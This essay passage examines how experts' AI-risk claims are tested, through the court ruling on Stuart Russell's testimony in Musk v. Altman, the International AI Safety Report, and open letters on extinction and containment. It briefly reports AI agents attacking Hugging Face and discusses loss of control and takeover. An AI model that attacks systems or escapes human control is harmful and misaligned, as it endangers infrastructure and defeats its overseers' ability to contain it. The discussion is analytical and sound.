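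An estimated probability of extinction, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%, would do badly on these questions because nobody can test it, nobody knows the error rate of such estimates, and experts' figures range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Russell's off-switch argument would do much better, because other researchers can check the mathematics and run experiments on real models.

A judge may also exclude an expert's opinion for reasons unrelated to the expert's competence. The opinion may be irrelevant to the case. Even if it is relevant, Rule 403 lets the judge exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Anyone citing a ruling as evidence of trespassing therefore has to check the judge's reason.

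### Russell's four opinions in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, sued it and its chief, Sam Altman, accusing them of betraying the non-profit by turning it into a business. Musk hired Russell as an expert witness, at $5,000 an hour according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes the motion, in which OpenAI's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Midas Project, a group that campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Altman's signature is awkward for OpenAI but doesn't make Russell's opinions more reliable.

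At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Russell's opinions lacked scientific authority and were only his personal views, though they did not dispute his academic credentials, according to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters. One lawyer objected especially to a figure he attributed to Russell, a 1% to 3% risk of existential disaster in each of ten years, saying that it had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families. Over the decade, that risk comes to between 10% and 26%, which is not far from Hinton's range. Musk's lawyers replied that they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that a risk existed.

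The judge ruled on 25 March, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted | He is qualified, and it bears on Musk's case |
| Without more investment in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks | Admitted | He is qualified, and it bears on Musk's case |
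| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | Admitted | His experience, and evidence of massive private investment |
| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | He relied on other people's probabilities, and they could prejudice the jury |

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to discuss AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it. She excluded his opinion about catastrophe because he cited probabilities of extinction without adopting them as his own, and an expert may not simply repeat to a jury what others have said out of court. She added that such unsupported figures risked unfair prejudice.

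The judge did not find that a computer scientist is the wrong person to discuss extinction. She came closest when she objected to figures that Russell had not produced himself, but she would have objected equally to a political scientist who repeated them.

Russell's opinion about incentives is the most open to the charge of trespassing, since it concerns what companies and governments want. OpenAI argued that it rested on his say-so and an anonymous news article. The judge was satisfied by his nearly fifty years of studying AI, his work on AI policy and the investment figures he cited. Ballantyne would probably have asked for more, because large investments show that companies expect profits but not how they weigh those profits against danger. Russell may well be right, though. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) describes a study by the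 research organization RAND, which found that rivals have reason to keep accelerating until they can coordinate.

The judge was willing to admit some rough numbers. In the same order, she allowed Musk's financial expert, Paul Wazzan, to tell the jury that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions. OpenAI complained that he had picked convenient factors. But Wazzan offered the estimate as his own and explained the four considerations behind it, so OpenAI's lawyers could question him on each. Russell might have had a better chance if he had made his own estimate and divided it into steps, as Carlsmith did, though he would still have had to overcome the worry about prejudice.

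### What the jury heard

Musk's lawyer Steve Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that he called it ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jury and told the judge, "We all could die because of AI." Gonzalez Rogers replied that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", and that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. Her reason this time was relevance. She also said that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". She was probably referring to the risks she had already allowed in her written order, though the phrase sounds more like a judgment about the evidence.

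Russell told the jury on 4 May that there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", and that whichever company reached artificial general intelligence first would have a very big advantage. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he also listed the risks of racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. His role did not include assessing OpenAI's safety policies, so his testimony could not show that the company had broken a promise to Musk.

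The jury therefore heard Russell on employment and psychosis, which economists and psychiatrists study, but not on whether a machine that resists correction could cause a catastrophe, which is much closer to his own research. Court rulings don't reliably show where a scientist's expertise ends. But court procedure has one great advantage over an interview, because the other side pays lawyers to look for weak points and the expert has to answer them. Journalists who repeat extinction figures seldom ask where they came from, but OpenAI's lawyers made Musk's side say whether Russell adopted the figures as his own.

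### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

Governments seeking scientific advice have no opposing lawyers to test it, so they often ask a large group to agree on a text. The International AI Safety Report began this way at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations gave him the job of chairing it at a meeting, and that the UN's climate panel was the model.

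In his note to the first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Bengio described an "extremely rapid collaboration" among 75 experts and said he wanted broader input for the next version. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which appeared in February 2026. The British government commissioned it. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the secretariat is part of the UK AI Security Institute. Staff at Mila, the institute Bengio founded, share the secretariat's work.

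A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists review early drafts of the parts they know about. The whole draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies, to senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content. Governments have less control over the text than over the climate panel's reports, where their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The writers also make no policy recommendations, which keeps them out of some of the disputes in which the pioneers are most likely to trespass.

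By a rough count, 17 of the 24 senior advisers are computer scientists or engineers. The others include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts. David Autor, another of the economists LeCun told people to consult, reviewed material informally. The government panel is also weighted towards technology. The members that *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists for the previous edition include several AI researchers, a Sony representative and a number of government officials.

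Ballantyne's remedy for trespassing is to have someone in the field check an outsider's answer, and the report comes closer to this than most of the pioneers' public statements do. Its chapter on jobs, for example, sets out what economists disagree about and why, without offering a computer scientist's guess about which of them are right. It describes research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment, and several studies that found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

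But readers still can't see who checked what. The writers warn that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual contributor. If Acemoglu objected to a sentence and the writers kept it, readers wouldn't know. The report has no place for advisers to publish a dissent, the way a judge can.

The report's choice of contributors can also be criticised. Bengio is the chair and Hinton and Russell are senior advisers, but LeCun is not listed as a writer, senior adviser or informal reviewer. He may have declined to take part, and Meta, where he worked until late 2025, reviewed the draft. Some prominent sceptics did contribute, including Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a member of the writing group. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay arguing that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

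Bengio has a more specific conflict of interest. The writers' "potentially promising" ways to prevent misaligned AI include systems that predict without pursuing goals of their own and could help oversee AI agents. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build something very similar. The idea may deserve its place, but it would look better if somebody else were responsible for that section.

### What the 2026 edition says about catastrophe

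The writers discuss catastrophe mainly under "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The section doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or the number of experts who hold each view.

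A member of Congress might find this disappointing, since hearing from Hinton and LeCun would have revealed the same disagreement. The report is more useful where it separates three conditions for losing control of an AI system, much like those Bengio later gave at the UN: the system's abilities, its tendency to misuse them, and where people deploy it. AI researchers have the best evidence on abilities and much of the evidence on tendencies. The report acknowledges that deployment depends heavily on economic incentives and strategic pressures, so economists and political scientists have more to contribute there.

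The writers are more willing to give numbers about technology. They report a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would soon speed up enough to match the six years from 2018 to 2024 in two years. Given the forecasting record, it makes sense to put numbers on technical progress but not on extinction.

The report covers evidence only up to December 2025. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was not a loss of control as the report defines it, but it is relevant to how well companies contain their systems, and a yearly report cannot cover such events as they happen.

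This edition is also narrower than the previous one. It leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio's reason is that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. This choice removes several subjects on which social scientists and lawyers have plenty of evidence, and gives more weight to risks for which the evidence comes partly from laboratory experiments and theory.

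### The 2023 statement on extinction

Open letters have much weaker controls, since anyone eligible can sign without explaining which parts they are competent to judge. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

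According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta, then LeCun's employer, did not. The signatories also included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

Hardly any of them could have judged the whole sentence from their own work. An AI researcher might know that nobody has a proven method of controlling a system much more capable than its makers. To call this danger a global priority, the researcher also has to believe that it could plausibly end in extinction, that governments can reduce it, and that it deserves attention that could otherwise go to other problems. Pandemic specialists could help compare the risks, but would have to take the claims about AI largely on trust.

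The sentence contains no probability, explanation or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both honestly sign it, so it is hard to accuse the signatories of overconfidence. Because it proposes no policy, the heads of three companies could also sign it and keep building the technology. The signatures show that many well-informed people think the danger is worth taking seriously, but not that they agree about how the disaster would happen or what to do about it.

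### The October 2026 letter on containment

On 13 October 2026, a group of 420 scientists published a longer and more specific letter, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). Hinton and Bengio signed it. The letter followed the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies. The table shows whose work is relevant to its main claims and requests.

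| Claim or request | Whose work bears on it |
|---|---|
| Preventing such incidents will take both more predictable models and stronger containment | AI and computer security researchers |
| Developers should at first disconnect models capable of hacking from the internet | Security researchers on whether it works, developers and economists on what it costs |
| Without immediate changes, future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure | Security researchers, and engineers who run power grids and other infrastructure |
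| An international body should set standards and record failures | International lawyers, political scientists and regulators |
| Organizations must report failures to this body, which should eventually make them public | Lawyers and specialists in accident reporting |

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor and signatory, told BetaKit that the drafters had talked to people in "both the AI and security communities" (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). The result is a good example of Ballantyne's remedy. Bengio knows why a model's behaviour is hard to predict, and signatories such as the cryptographer Dan Boneh know a great deal about how attackers get past defences, so the two groups can check each other's part of the argument for containment.

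The drafters also considered the view that LeCun holds. They wrote that one could see the incidents as evidence of badly aligned AI or as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and that both problems needed work. Someone who blames the incidents entirely on bad engineering could therefore still support stronger containment. Reuters (2026) reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* that LeCun did not sign.

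The signatories have less authority on the international body. They recommend consulting governments and a wide range of AI and cybersecurity experts about it, but don't mention lawyers, political scientists or people who have run similar bodies. A few signatories come from such fields, including Ron Deibert, a political scientist who directs the Citizen Lab in Toronto. Specialists might, for example, question the demand that failures eventually be published. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, because people are more willing to admit errors when they don't expect punishment. AI companies might likewise look less hard for failures if they had to publish every one.

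Officials already disagree about whether the world needs such a body. Reuters reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thought the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international board to regulate testing and release. Both have political reasons for their positions, but they probably know more than most of the signatories about what governments will accept.

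The prediction about infrastructure goes furthest beyond the evidence. The signatories say future incidents "will be far more damaging" unless practices change at once. They give no date or probability, and the weaker claim that incidents "could be" far more damaging would have supported the same recommendations.

Even so, the letter's claims are more cautious than those Hinton made on his own. According to Constantin, he said in a Guardian interview published the same day that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. He added, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." The letter does not mention extinction or give a deadline for adapting to superior machines, and many of the security researchers who signed it might have refused if it had.
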